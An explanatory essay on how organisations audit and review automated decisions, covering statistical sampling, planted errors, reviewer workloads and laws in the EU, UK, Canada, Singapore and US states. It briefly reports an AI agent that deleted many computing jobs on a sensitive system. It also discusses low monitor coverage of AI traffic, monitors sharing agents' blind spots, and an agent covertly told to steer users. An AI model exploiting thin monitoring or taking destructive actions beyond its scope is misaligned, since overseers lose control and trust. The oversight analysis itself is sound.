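An organization that checks some categories of output less often than others can put a category in the wrong tier. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's report, lists how much of each kind of internal traffic the monitors examine. Coverage is 100% for some common coding tools, and 25%, 5%, 0.2% or about 0.02% for other traffic. According to the blogger, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of one kind of risk occurred in traffic with 0.2% coverage. If ten bad transcripts occur in traffic sampled randomly at that rate, the chance of catching at least one is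 about 2%.

A tier with low coverage therefore needs a sample large enough to show whether low coverage is still appropriate. The tier also needs to be reassessed after any serious incident in it, even if incidents have been rare.

### Audit samples

How large an audit sample has to be depends on the difference the organisation wants to detect. Suppose 8% of the marketplace's blocks are wrong for sellers who write in a second language and 3% are wrong for everyone else. The standard approximation for the number of files needed from each group is

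n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are really equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. With 0.08 and 0.03, the result is 7.84 × 0.1027 / 0.0025, or about 322 files per group.

If experienced staff spend 20 minutes on each of the 644 files, the audit takes 215 hours, less than two days' work for the team of twenty. It can establish that a gap exists but measures its size only roughly. If the auditors find 8% and 3%, the true gap could plausibly be from 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Detecting a smaller gap takes many more files, about 5,300 per group to distinguish 4% from 3%.

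The same 644 files are enough whether the software makes 20,000 decisions a day or 2 million, provided they are a fair sample, so an organisation can still measure its software when there are too many decisions to check them all. But checking the sample corrects very few mistakes. At these rates, the auditors would find about 35 wrongly blocked listings, and every other seller whose listing was wrongly blocked would have to complain.

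The earlier rule applies to very low error rates. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 independent cases can conclude that the rate is below about 1%, because at a true rate of 1% the chance of finding none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This assumes that the auditor notices every error. An auditor who notices 40% of errors can conclude only that the rate is below about 2.5%, and the difference may matter to an organisation that wants to stop reviewing.

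Auditors need to oversample small groups. If second-language sellers account for 4% of blocked listings, a random sample of 644 contains about 26 of theirs, which is far too few. A random sample would have to include about 8,050 files to contain 322. Drawing 322 from each group separately takes only 644 files, but the auditor then has to weight the results by each group's real share. If the error rate is 8% for second-language sellers and 3% for everyone else, pooling the two samples without weighting would give an overall rate of 5.5%, when the true figure is 0.04 × 8% + 0.96 × 3% = 3.2%.

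An organisation can oversample a group only if it knows or can estimate who belongs to it. Comparing more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

An auditor can't sample what the organisation hasn't recorded. The summary on ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive system. It was working for an employee whose AI use the company didn't log, and staff learned of the problem from the damage. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Similarly, a lender might have no record of applicants who gave up halfway through an automated form.

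The labels can also be wrong. Suppose the marketplace's auditors, like its software, treat clumsy English as suspicious. Of the 26 wrongful blocks among the 322 second-language listings, they accept 16 as justified and report 10. They also report 10 from the other sample, so the measured error rates are equal and the marketplace concludes that its software is fair. A larger sample would make the marketplace more confident in this wrong conclusion because it would not correct the auditors' bias.

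A second auditor helps if they don't share the first one's prejudice. The marketplace could also restore some disputed listings where the possible harm is small and see whether buyers complain. To test for the prejudice directly, it could give some auditors a listing in fluent English and others the same listing in clumsy English, then compare their verdicts.

### Planted errors

An audit sample measures the software's error rate, but not how many errors ordinary reviewers catch. An organisation can measure that by planting errors it already knows about. The US Transportation Security Administration, for example, routinely projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, as Pistillo and colleagues describe. American clinical laboratories likewise have to process samples whose results only the tester knows, or face sanctions.

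About 92 planted errors are enough to estimate a detection rate near 40% to within 10 percentage points. To detect a difference between reviewers catching 60% of the errors about one group and 40% of those about another, the marketplace needs about 94 planted errors per group. It should also plant correct decisions that look odd, because a reviewer who overturns everything would get a perfect score on a test that contains only errors.

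Results from planted errors probably overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. People behave differently when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, and the planted errors include only the kinds somebody thought of. A reviewer might catch every misspelt name and still miss a credit bureau fault that nobody yet knows about. Planting also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers more alert. That helps while the planting continues, but a detection rate from a month with many planted errors may not hold in a month with none. The organisation also has to make sure that a planted refusal never reaches a real applicant.

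AI companies have tested their monitoring software by planting flaws for it to catch, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who read what the software flags. They propose that companies report the share of planted flaws that get past both the software and the people.

### Limits on each reviewer's load

An organisation can plant errors in the files to find the workload at which checking starts to fail. Suppose the marketplace varies the number of files per reviewer and measures the share of planted errors caught at each workload. In the hypothetical figures in the table, 5% of decisions are wrong and reviewers overturn 1% of the correct ones at every workload.

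| Files per reviewer per day | Detection rate | Mistakes corrected in 100 working days | Mistakes introduced | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 40% | 240 | 114 | 126 |
| 160 | 36% | 288 | 152 | 136 |
| 200 | 28% | 280 | 190 | 90 |
| 240 | 20% | 240 | 228 | 12 |

A reviewer with 240 files corrects no more mistakes than one with 120 and introduces twice as many. A manager who rewards speed would favour the reviewer with 240 files, even though that reviewer's work has almost no value. *Flow-by-Flow* recommends a limit safely below the point where error rates begin to rise, which here means about 120 files. The net gain is slightly smaller than at 160 files, but the lower limit leaves a margin for a bad week.

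The paper proposes setting the limit in hours rather than files, because some files take much longer than others. Reviewers stop when the hours run out and carry the remaining files over. This protects the quality of each check but lets the queue grow. If 130 hours of work arrive each day and the team completes 120, the queue reaches 600 hours after 60 working days, and a new file waits five working days. A growing queue is at least easier to notice than checks becoming superficial.

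To stop the queue growing, the institution has to restrict what enters it. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes doing this with a score that clerks or software can calculate by counting. For a patent application, they divide each feature, such as the number of claims or pages, by the usual number, treat any result below 1 as 1, and multiply the results. With equal weights, an application with twice the usual claims and three times the usual pages scores 6. Applicants who exceed a set score, or submit more than their allowance, have to wait in person for each extra submission, and wealthy applicants can't avoid the wait by paying a fee.

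In a simulation with assumed inputs, this design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone. In most runs, that advantage disappeared if the effect on workload faded within about six years.

The design suits a patent office better than a lender or a marketplace. Applicants create much of a patent office's volume, but a marketplace's own software determines how many listings it blocks. It would be unfair to make sellers wait because the software blocks so many listings, when the marketplace could have it block fewer. A score based on length would also count against people with complicated lives, whom software is most likely to misread, such as a loan applicant with three part-time jobs and documents from two countries.

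### Letting software read first

The last option is to have a second AI system check every output and pass the suspicious ones to people. Suppose such a system flags 2,400 of the marketplace's 20,000 decisions, and these contain 700 of the 1,000 mistakes. Reviewers who catch 40% of them correct 280 mistakes and introduce 17, for a net gain of 263. Spending the same hours on a random selection gained 25. Reviewers may also catch more than 40%, because mistakes are no longer rare and make up 29% of what they read.

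The other 300 mistakes are among the 17,600 decisions that nobody opens, but organisations tend to check the flagged decisions instead. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a careful version of AI-assisted grading. The researchers gave an AI model an informal description of each kind of misbehaviour, had it write detailed grading instructions, and edited these by hand. They then tried the instructions on 100 randomly chosen runs, spot-checked cases that the model had rated severe, and revised the instructions based on the results. This suited their main aim of avoiding false alarms in severe cases. An organisation that worries about missed mistakes also has to read a sample of what the AI did not flag.

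It has to do so for each group, since the checking system can be biased even when the reviewers aren't. If the system overlooks more of the mistakes about second-language sellers, those mistakes never reach a person. Reviewers could find this out by reading unflagged decisions, but it would take a lot of reading. To detect a difference between an error rate of 1% in one group's unflagged decisions and 2% in another's, they would have to read about 2,315 from each group, which would take the whole team almost two full days.

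Testing with planted errors takes no reviewer time here because software does the reading, so the marketplace can run thousands of tests. It can take a wrongly blocked listing, write one version in fluent English and one in clumsy English, and see whether the system flags both. About 79 planted errors per group are enough to distinguish a detection rate of 80% from one of 60%.

The two systems may also make the same mistakes. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they monitor. If both learned from similar data, both may misread the same foreign payslip with high confidence.

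What the AI shows reviewers matters too. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people whose AI agent had secretly been told to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. A reviewer who reads only an AI-written summary of a flagged file could be steered in a similar way, so at least some reviewers should see the original file first.

*Flow-by-Flow* objects that if AI checks AI, somebody still has to check the checker. That is true, but people can do this by reviewing a sample, which doesn't have to grow with the volume of decisions. Sampling helps the people affected by individual mistakes much less. At 2 million decisions a day, the same error rates would leave 30,000 mistakes a day in the unflagged files. The marketplace could estimate that number quite well but still not know which 30,000 decisions to correct.

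## What the law requires and how it ties review to risk

An organisation that can't read all its outputs needs to know which ones the law requires a person to consider. Legislators have specified this in two ways. Some set a threshold, so that safeguards apply only when a decision is automated enough and serious enough. Others use *risk tiers*, which rank classes of use by possible harm and set how much review each needs. Under a threshold, a company may be able to avoid the rule by hiring a reviewer, so the rule's effect depends on what counts as a reviewer.

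### The European threshold

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Ending a welfare benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect, which is what happened to the woman with the previous tenant's debt.

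Article 22 forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. *Automated Recruitment*, a guide from the compliance company Privacy Track, explains that an organisation relying on a contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. So if the lender can show that it needs automation to handle loan contracts, it may refuse the woman overnight without anyone reading her file, as long as somebody with real authority reopens it when she asks.

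Of the terms in the earlier formula, Article 22's two conditions depend only on the harm from a mistake (H), not on how often the software is wrong, how many of its mistakes a reviewer would catch, or the cost. That makes sense if the article's purpose is to guarantee a hearing. It is a crude way to reduce mistakes, because the same rule applies to a nearly perfect model and a terrible one.

The lower boundary is also uncertain. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which deal with online platforms, do not rule out that showing someone particular content could be a "decision" under Article 22 when it can have serious consequences. A feed that keeps showing self-harm videos to a depressed teenager seems a likelier candidate than a poor song recommendation, which hardly seems to affect anyone significantly. Because the legal question is about the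 possible consequences for the person, the same kind of software can be covered in one use and not in another.

Other countries have adopted similar thresholds. In South Korea, people have a right to refuse an automated decision, or to ask for an explanation, if it significantly affects their rights or obligations. The EDPB noted this when it reviewed the country's privacy law in November 2026.

### When somebody else acts on the score

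After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that it makes no decision, because it only calculates a number and the bank chooses what to do with it.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a bad score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also worried that applicants would lose protection if only the bank counted as making a decision. The bureau would then owe them no explanation under these rules, and the bank couldn't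 explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The ruling makes it less important who formally makes the final decision. If the score settles the matter in practice, Article 22 covers the bureau even when a bank employee signs every refusal. But the Court didn't say how heavily the bank must rely on the score. A high rate of agreement with the score doesn't by itself show whether the bank's staff checked the files, so a court needs evidence of how they work.

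### Britain moves review to the appeal stage

The United Kingdom kept the two conditions but relaxed the rules that apply when they are met. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's version of the GDPR replaced Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

Article 22A covers a *significant decision*, one with legal or similarly significant effects. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* explains that such a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. To judge this, an organisation must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The law firm Pinsent Masons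 says an organisation may automate most other decisions in many circumstances if people can make representations, obtain meaningful human intervention and challenge the result. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does and doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

A British lender no longer has to fit an overnight refusal into one of three exceptions, though the applicant keeps her right to a hearing afterwards. Protection therefore depends more on appeals, which help only the people who make them. A parallel rule for the police and other law enforcement bodies applies only to decisions with adverse effects, so it excludes those that only benefit the person.

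### The EU's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act first classifies software by its purpose. It bans a few uses and puts others on a high-risk list, Annex III, which includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A credit-scoring system is on the list whether or not a loan officer signs the refusals.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, moved the date for the Annex III uses to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the same date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. These sections contain the rule on human oversight (Article 14) and the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems.

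Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. The developer must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. The oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

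These rules do not require a person to approve every output. A lender could comply by having an officer monitor refusals and step in on exceptions. The Act requires a specific number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows exceptions for some police and border uses.

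The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is probably the weakest part of Article 14, since a warning didn't stop the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study from favouring men. If the designers of the lender's system respond to the duty with a warning banner, they will have evidence of compliance but probably won't reduce the bias much. It would be more useful to let an officer record a judgement before seeing the score.

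The tier also covers uses with different levels of risk. In the earlier example, the expected harm from a mortgage application was fifty times that from a request for a higher credit-card limit, but an AI system that assesses creditworthiness for either would be on the list. The lender has to work out the difference itself when it matches oversight to risk.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making grades systems used by federal agencies much more finely. Before launch, an agency completes a questionnaire about the system, the decision and the people it affects. The answers produce a score, which determines the system's level.

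| Level | Likely impact | Share of the maximum score | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | 0–25% | Software may |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | 26–50% | Software may |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | 51–75% | A person must |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | 76–100% | A person must |

Reversibility therefore affects the amount of review directly, whereas in the formula it had to be added separately. Levels III and IV require the same human decision, but the head of the department must approve a Level III system, while the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system. This approval requirement is similar to Green's idea that an accountable body should agree to an algorithm before an agency uses it.

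An agency can lower a system's impact level by adopting other safeguards. If the agency's answers about safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the tool deducts 15% from the impact score. A system that scores 55% then drops from Level III to Level II, and the agency no longer needs a person to make the final decision. That could be worthwhile, since thorough testing may prevent more mistakes than a tired official does. But the agency fills in the questionnaire itself, and most of the points are for having a safeguard, regardless of how well it works.

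The directive also covers software that assists an official, so adding an official doesn't remove the duty to assess the system.

### Singapore's matrix

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, voluntary guidance for private companies last revised in 2020, classifies decisions by whether the severity and probability of potential harm are high or low. The company then chooses whether a person should approve each output, supervise the system, or have no involvement. In one of the framework's examples, an online shop can recommend food products without human involvement because a poor recommendation would do little harm.

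The standard risk formula multiplies these same two factors, but the matrix keeps them separate. The lender's card requests, with frequent but minor mistakes, and its mortgage decisions, with rare but serious ones, therefore fall in opposite corners. Multiplication can hide this difference. An error rate of 4% with harm of €2,000 gives the same expected harm as the mortgages, €80, although losing a house is a different kind of harm from losing a few months' savings. The framework also includes whether the harm is reversible and whether involving a person is feasible.

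The matrix sets no threshold for "high", so two banks with identical mortgage models could choose different levels of review and both follow the guidance. Neither axis measures how good the reviewers are. High severity points towards more review even when officers would introduce more errors than they corrected, as in the example with 2% errors.

### Authority, competence, information and time

Both designs need a definition of real review. The EU's data protection authorities gave an influential one in their 2018 guidelines. Under these guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

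California and Colorado have written comparable tests that take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) sets out California's test, which is part of the rules under the state's consumer privacy law. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the evidence that employers can use under Colorado's test. The table compares both with the European texts.

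| | EU guidelines of 2018 | EU AI Act | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To change the decision | To oversee the system | To make or change the decision | To carry out one's own review |
| Competence | To change the decision | Competence and training | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Expertise in the subject |
| Information | All relevant data | Enough to interpret the output | The output and any other relevant information | Substantial information besides the output |
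| Time | Not named | Only as part of "support" | Not named | The time reasonably necessary |

Colorado's explicit mention of time matters because of how overload affects reviewers. Cigna's doctors had the authority and medical training to reject a proposed denial, but they allegedly lacked the time to do so.

The requirement for information may help even more, because reviewers in the Swiss experiment added nothing useful when they had only the model's own data. Colorado's requirement of "substantial information besides the output" would rule out reviews like the Dutch one, in which the official saw only that an application had a high score.

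A reviewer often depends on the software's supplier for this information. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a first draft of the state's rules, called for developers to explain, where appropriate, how to find the main factors behind an output and what a customer needs to know to adjust the system.

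All four requirements concern the conditions for review, however, so an organisation can meet them all without finding out how many wrong outputs its reviewers catch. An expert with an hour per file can still accept nearly everything. If a lender planted errors and reported that its reviewers caught 40% of them, a regulator would learn more from that than from a job description, but none of the four tests in the table depends on a detection rate.

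### The price of a token reviewer

California's privacy rules are the clearest example of what a company gains from having a reviewer. They apply to technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which Zweifel-Keegan explains as using the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A covered business must tell people about the technology before using it and explain its output to them on request. It must also let them either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, with some exceptions. A business whose staff pass the three-part test in the table has none of these duties for that decision.

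Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants a year. An employee on €30 an hour who clicks "confirm" after five seconds costs about 4 cents per refusal, or €417 a year. Real checks at €15 each would cost €150,000. The five-second review fails the legal test, but from outside it looks the same as a real check, because both involve a named employee, a written procedure and a confirmation in every file. Unless someone investigates, the lender can get the legal benefit of real checks while paying only for token ones.

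Genuine review can also leave a gap in protection. The nine officers who each checked ten refusals considered their files properly and would pass any of the tests above. If their review exempts the lender from the rule, the southern applicants lose the notice and explanation that might have led them to compare their results. Anti-discrimination law still protects them, but they would first have to notice the pattern.

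### What New York's employers did

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated hiring tools depending on the role a human plays in the decision. The law doesn't require human review, but employers may use a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, a summary of the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

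*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that an independent auditor must divide the selection rate for each race or gender category by the rate for the most favoured category. The law does not require anyone to act on a bad result.

The loophole is in the city's definition of a covered tool. The law applies only when the tool's output is the sole factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. An employer can therefore say that its recruiters weigh the score along with other factors, decide that the law doesn't apply, and publish nothing. It doesn't have to show anyone how it reached that conclusion.

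For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13, about 3%.

The study doesn't show that almost every employer broke the law. An employer with no audit online may use no such tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its recruiters' role takes the tool out of scope. It may also be ignoring the law, or have put the audit where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can distinguish lawful silence from a violation. The study therefore doesn't measure how many employers used human involvement as an excuse, but it shows that they could do so without outsiders being able to tell, which is nearly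 as bad for a regulator.

The audits that did appear are also suspect because nearly all reported ratios above 0.8, the traditional warning level. The tools may have been that balanced, but an employer that sees a ratio of 0.6 in its draft audit has a strong reason to reconsider whether the law covers it, and the law leaves that decision to the employer. If some employers withheld unfavorable audits for this reason, the published ratios are skewed toward good results and are weak evidence about hiring software in general.

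Even a complete set of audits would not show what the recruiters contributed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules don't specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole process in which people use it. At Jobindex, the software alone had a ratio of 0.710 and the recruiters' final choices had a ratio of 0.854, so the two kinds of audit would have put the company on opposite sides of 0.8.

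### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

Colorado has tried to close the loophole by changing who must prove what. Its statute, which Governor Polis signed in May 2026, covers software whose output "materially influences" an important decision about someone. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. By itself, this test would let an employer claim that the score made no difference.

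Staney reports that the Attorney General's rules, adopted on 19 November, presume that a score, ranking or recommendation influenced a decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently examined substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so.

In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it by documenting the review. If a manager just hires the first name on the ranked list, there is no review to document. In New York, both employers could have said nothing about how they used the scores.

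The experiments support the presumption fairly well. In the studies by Agudo and colleagues and by Wilson and colleagues, the AI's advice swayed people's judgements. In the Wilson study, it swayed even some people who said it hadn't been important to them. A manager can therefore sincerely report that their judgement was independent when the score has changed it.

The same findings are a problem for the rebuttal. Evidence that a manager held interviews shows that the manager had other reasons available, but it doesn't show that the score had no effect. The strongest evidence would be a decision recorded before anyone opened the score, so an employer that wants to rely on the rebuttal would benefit from collecting it. However, the presumption also covers scores that a manager sees later while still deciding.

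The list of evidence an employer may cite includes a decision that departed from the software's output. A departure shows that the reviewer was able to disagree, but it can also make the result worse, as it often did in Sele and Chugunova's experiment. An employer could collect this evidence by overruling a few good recommendations every month, which would harm the candidates concerned.

Businesses object for a different reason. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked the state to narrow the presumption to the standard in the statute. The request has some merit, since the legislature required an effect on the outcome and the rules presume one because somebody looked. The counterargument is that only the employer knows what its manager read and for how long, so without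 the presumption, a rejected candidate or the state would have to prove what happened in a review they didn't witness. The Chamber also wanted at least a year to comply after publication or, failing that, staged deadlines.

If the law applies and the decision goes against the candidate, the employer has 30 days to explain the software's role. A candidate who asks for a human review must get a confirmation within 10 days and a result within 45, and AI may not assist in that review. This ban makes the second reviewer less likely to be influenced by the same score or by another system's summary.

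The Colorado Department of Law's August draft shows how specific the explanation could be. In one example, an employer tells a candidate that the automated score counted as much as the scores from the employees who interviewed them. A reference to "internal standards" wouldn't be enough. An explanation this specific commits the employer to an account of the human role that an investigator can check against the employer's records.

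Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and an employer gets 60 days to fix a violation. xAI has challenged the law in court, and enforcement is on hold until two weeks after the judge rules, Staney reports. The presumption determines only whether the law covers a tool, not whether anyone discriminated.

Colorado's new statute does less for group fairness than the one it replaced, though it asks for better evidence about the person who reviews a file. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, the legislature dropped the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Those assessments might have shown an employer a gap between groups.

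### California's bill on dismissals

California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", combines a ban with a review duty. The legislature passed it in 2026, after Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill with the same nickname in 2025. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) reported in early September that the bill had gone to Newsom and that its duties would start on 1 July 2027 if he signed it.

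The bill would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relied *primarily* on one, a person would have to review and corroborate its output, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney). Workers would have a right to know that their employer had used AI to discipline or dismiss them, and could ask to see the data behind the decision.

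To "corroborate" means more than to sign off. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer because she was inactive for 50 minutes on each of three days. A manager who rereads the activity log confirms only that the software counted the logged minutes correctly. To corroborate the misconduct, the manager would need independent evidence, such as the shift supervisor's account, and might learn that the conveyor had broken down.

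The bill would cover a wide range of software, because an "output" includes any information, prediction, score, recommendation or conclusion that the system generates, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The second trigger means an employer gains little from a token reviewer, since adding one turns sole reliance into primary reliance and the review duty then applies. The weak point is the word "primarily", because an employer could say that the software was one consideration among several, as New York's employers could. The provisions that CDF Labor Law and the senator's office describe include no counterpart to Colorado's presumption.

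### Inspecting what reviewers do

European authorities already have a legal test that excludes token review, so they plan to check how organisations apply it. In November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027. National authorities that choose to join will examine candidate-screening tools, the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing, and the related right of access, which lets candidates find out how an employer used their data.

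The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has called on businesses to review their automated recruitment, according to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026). The ICO opened a consultation on new guidance about automated decisions in March.

Cases with no reviewer are the easiest to assess. Uber's was one, and the EDPB lists a second violation in that case, of the duty to inform people when collecting their data. A recruiter who approves rejections all day is harder to assess. Privacy Track recommends looking at how often reviewers depart from the tool, whether they can see the underlying data, how much time they have and whether they get in trouble for overriding it. It also warns that a tool can decide the outcome without issuing a rejection, by leaving low-ranked candidates out of the recruiter's default view.

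That last arrangement may be the most common way for a process to look reviewed when it isn't. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and the software shows a recruiter the top 40. She has the authority, the expertise and the full CVs, and she spends ten minutes on each applicant. Her choice among the 40 is clearly a human decision, but nobody reviewed the other 360. To determine whether their rejections were "based solely" on automated processing, an inspector would need the log of which applications anyone opened, rather than the recruiter's notes on the 40.

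## When review can be left out, and what should replace it

Some automated decisions, such as a phone's spelling corrections, are too minor to need human review. But an organisation saves money by classifying its own software as low risk, so that classification should depend on conditions that someone else can check.

### Five conditions

An organisation can leave out case-by-case review if all of these hold:

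1. A single mistake does little harm.
2. Somebody can easily undo it.
3. The affected person notices it and can correct it.
4. The output doesn't decide anyone's access to work, money, housing, care or liberty.
5. No group gets far more than its share of the mistakes.

The first condition follows from the expected-harm formula. Even a perfect reviewer costs more than they save if the error rate times the harm per mistake is less than the cost of a check. If 5% of outputs are wrong and a reviewer paid €30 an hour spends ten seconds on each output, review costs more than it saves when the average mistake does less than about €1.67 of harm. An organisation can work this out without knowing how good its reviewers are.

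The next two conditions stop a small harm from growing. Roughly,

H = h × t + L

where h is the harm a mistake does each day, t is the number of days until somebody corrects it, and L is the harm that remains afterwards. Easy reversal keeps L small, and an affected person who notices keeps t short. Suppose an invitation to a job interview lands in an applicant's spam folder. If she finds it that evening, she has lost a minute. If she finds it after the interview date, moving it to her inbox does her no good.

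The affected person is often the best reviewer. For example, a writer knows which word she meant, while an employee of the software company would have to guess.

The fourth condition applies regardless of how much harm an average mistake does, because people are owed a hearing about such decisions. A system can fail this condition without needing a person to approve every output in advance. The lender doesn't have to check every request for a higher credit-card limit, but a refused customer should still be able to reach someone.

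The fifth condition has to compare rates of mistakes, because the largest group will usually suffer the most mistakes simply because of its size. If a tenth of users suffer 30% of the mistakes, they experience almost four times as many per person, on average, as other users. A reviewer who checks one output at a time would miss this, as the nine loan officers did, so a use that fails only the fifth condition needs testing by group and a better model.

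### From spelling to job applications

The table applies the conditions to five common uses.

| | Little harm | Easy to undo | Affected person notices | No decision about access | Mistakes evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Not for unusual names |
| Music recommendation | For listeners | For listeners | Listeners do, musicians don't | For listeners | Needs a test |
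| Spam filter | Usually | If it keeps the message | Only if the recipient looks | While it only sorts messages | Needs a test |
| Sorting documents | Usually | Until a deadline passes | Rarely | If it doesn't judge the contents | Needs a test |
| Ranking job applicants | No | Not once the job is filled | Rarely | No | Needs a test |

Spelling correction comes closest to meeting all five. The writer sees the change and can reverse it with a keystroke. It fails when nobody is watching, as when a program wrongly changes 5,000 surnames in a customer database overnight. It also serves people badly when it doesn't recognise their names, because they have to fix the same mistake repeatedly.

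A music service meets the conditions for its listeners, who can skip a song. It may not meet them for musicians, who can lose income, as in the earlier example, but can't see when the service doesn't recommend their music.

A spam filter also affects both the sender and the recipient. The recipient sees the junk that gets through but not a genuine message the filter hides, and the sender may assume it arrived. A filter that deletes messages instead of moving them to a folder fails the second condition as well.

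In document sorting, a clerk who finds a letter in the wrong folder can forward it. But the person who wrote it doesn't know where it went, and an appeal misfiled under "general correspondence" may sit there until the deadline has passed.

Software that ranks job applicants fails the first four conditions, and nobody knows whether it meets the fifth until they measure it. An employer that uses it needs both real review and testing by group.

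### What official texts exempt

The EU's AI Act lets some systems on its high-risk list escape the high-risk duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, the official text of the rule, a system qualifies if it does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
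- performs a preparatory task for an assessment

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. The supplier judges for itself whether the exemption applies, but must document its reasoning and register the system. Music recommenders and ordinary spam filters don't need the exemption, because they aren't on the list.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the four conditions narrowly. Software may sort school applications by the grade applied for, but it loses the exemption if it labels documents "useful" or "less useful". A supplier can't make a system low-risk just by requiring a human to be involved, whereas under other laws a token reviewer can be enough to avoid the rules. The guidelines won't be binding. The newsletter *EU AI Regulation Decoded* (2026)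 reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

These exemptions depend mainly on how far the software is from the decision, whereas the five conditions above concern what happens to people when the software is wrong. The Commission states that once a system meets one of the four conditions, its risk is not assessed separately. A supplier therefore doesn't have to show that anyone would notice a mistake or that mistakes are evenly spread. The exemption lifts the other high-risk duties as well as human oversight, so it can remove both review and its substitutes.

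The profiling rule complicates one of those substitutes. In the Commission's examples, software that looks for bias in anonymised records of past hiring is exempt, but software that evaluates individual recruiters while looking for unusual decisions is high-risk. An employer who wants to know which recruiter treats women differently therefore faces more duties than one who only wants to know whether any recruiter does.

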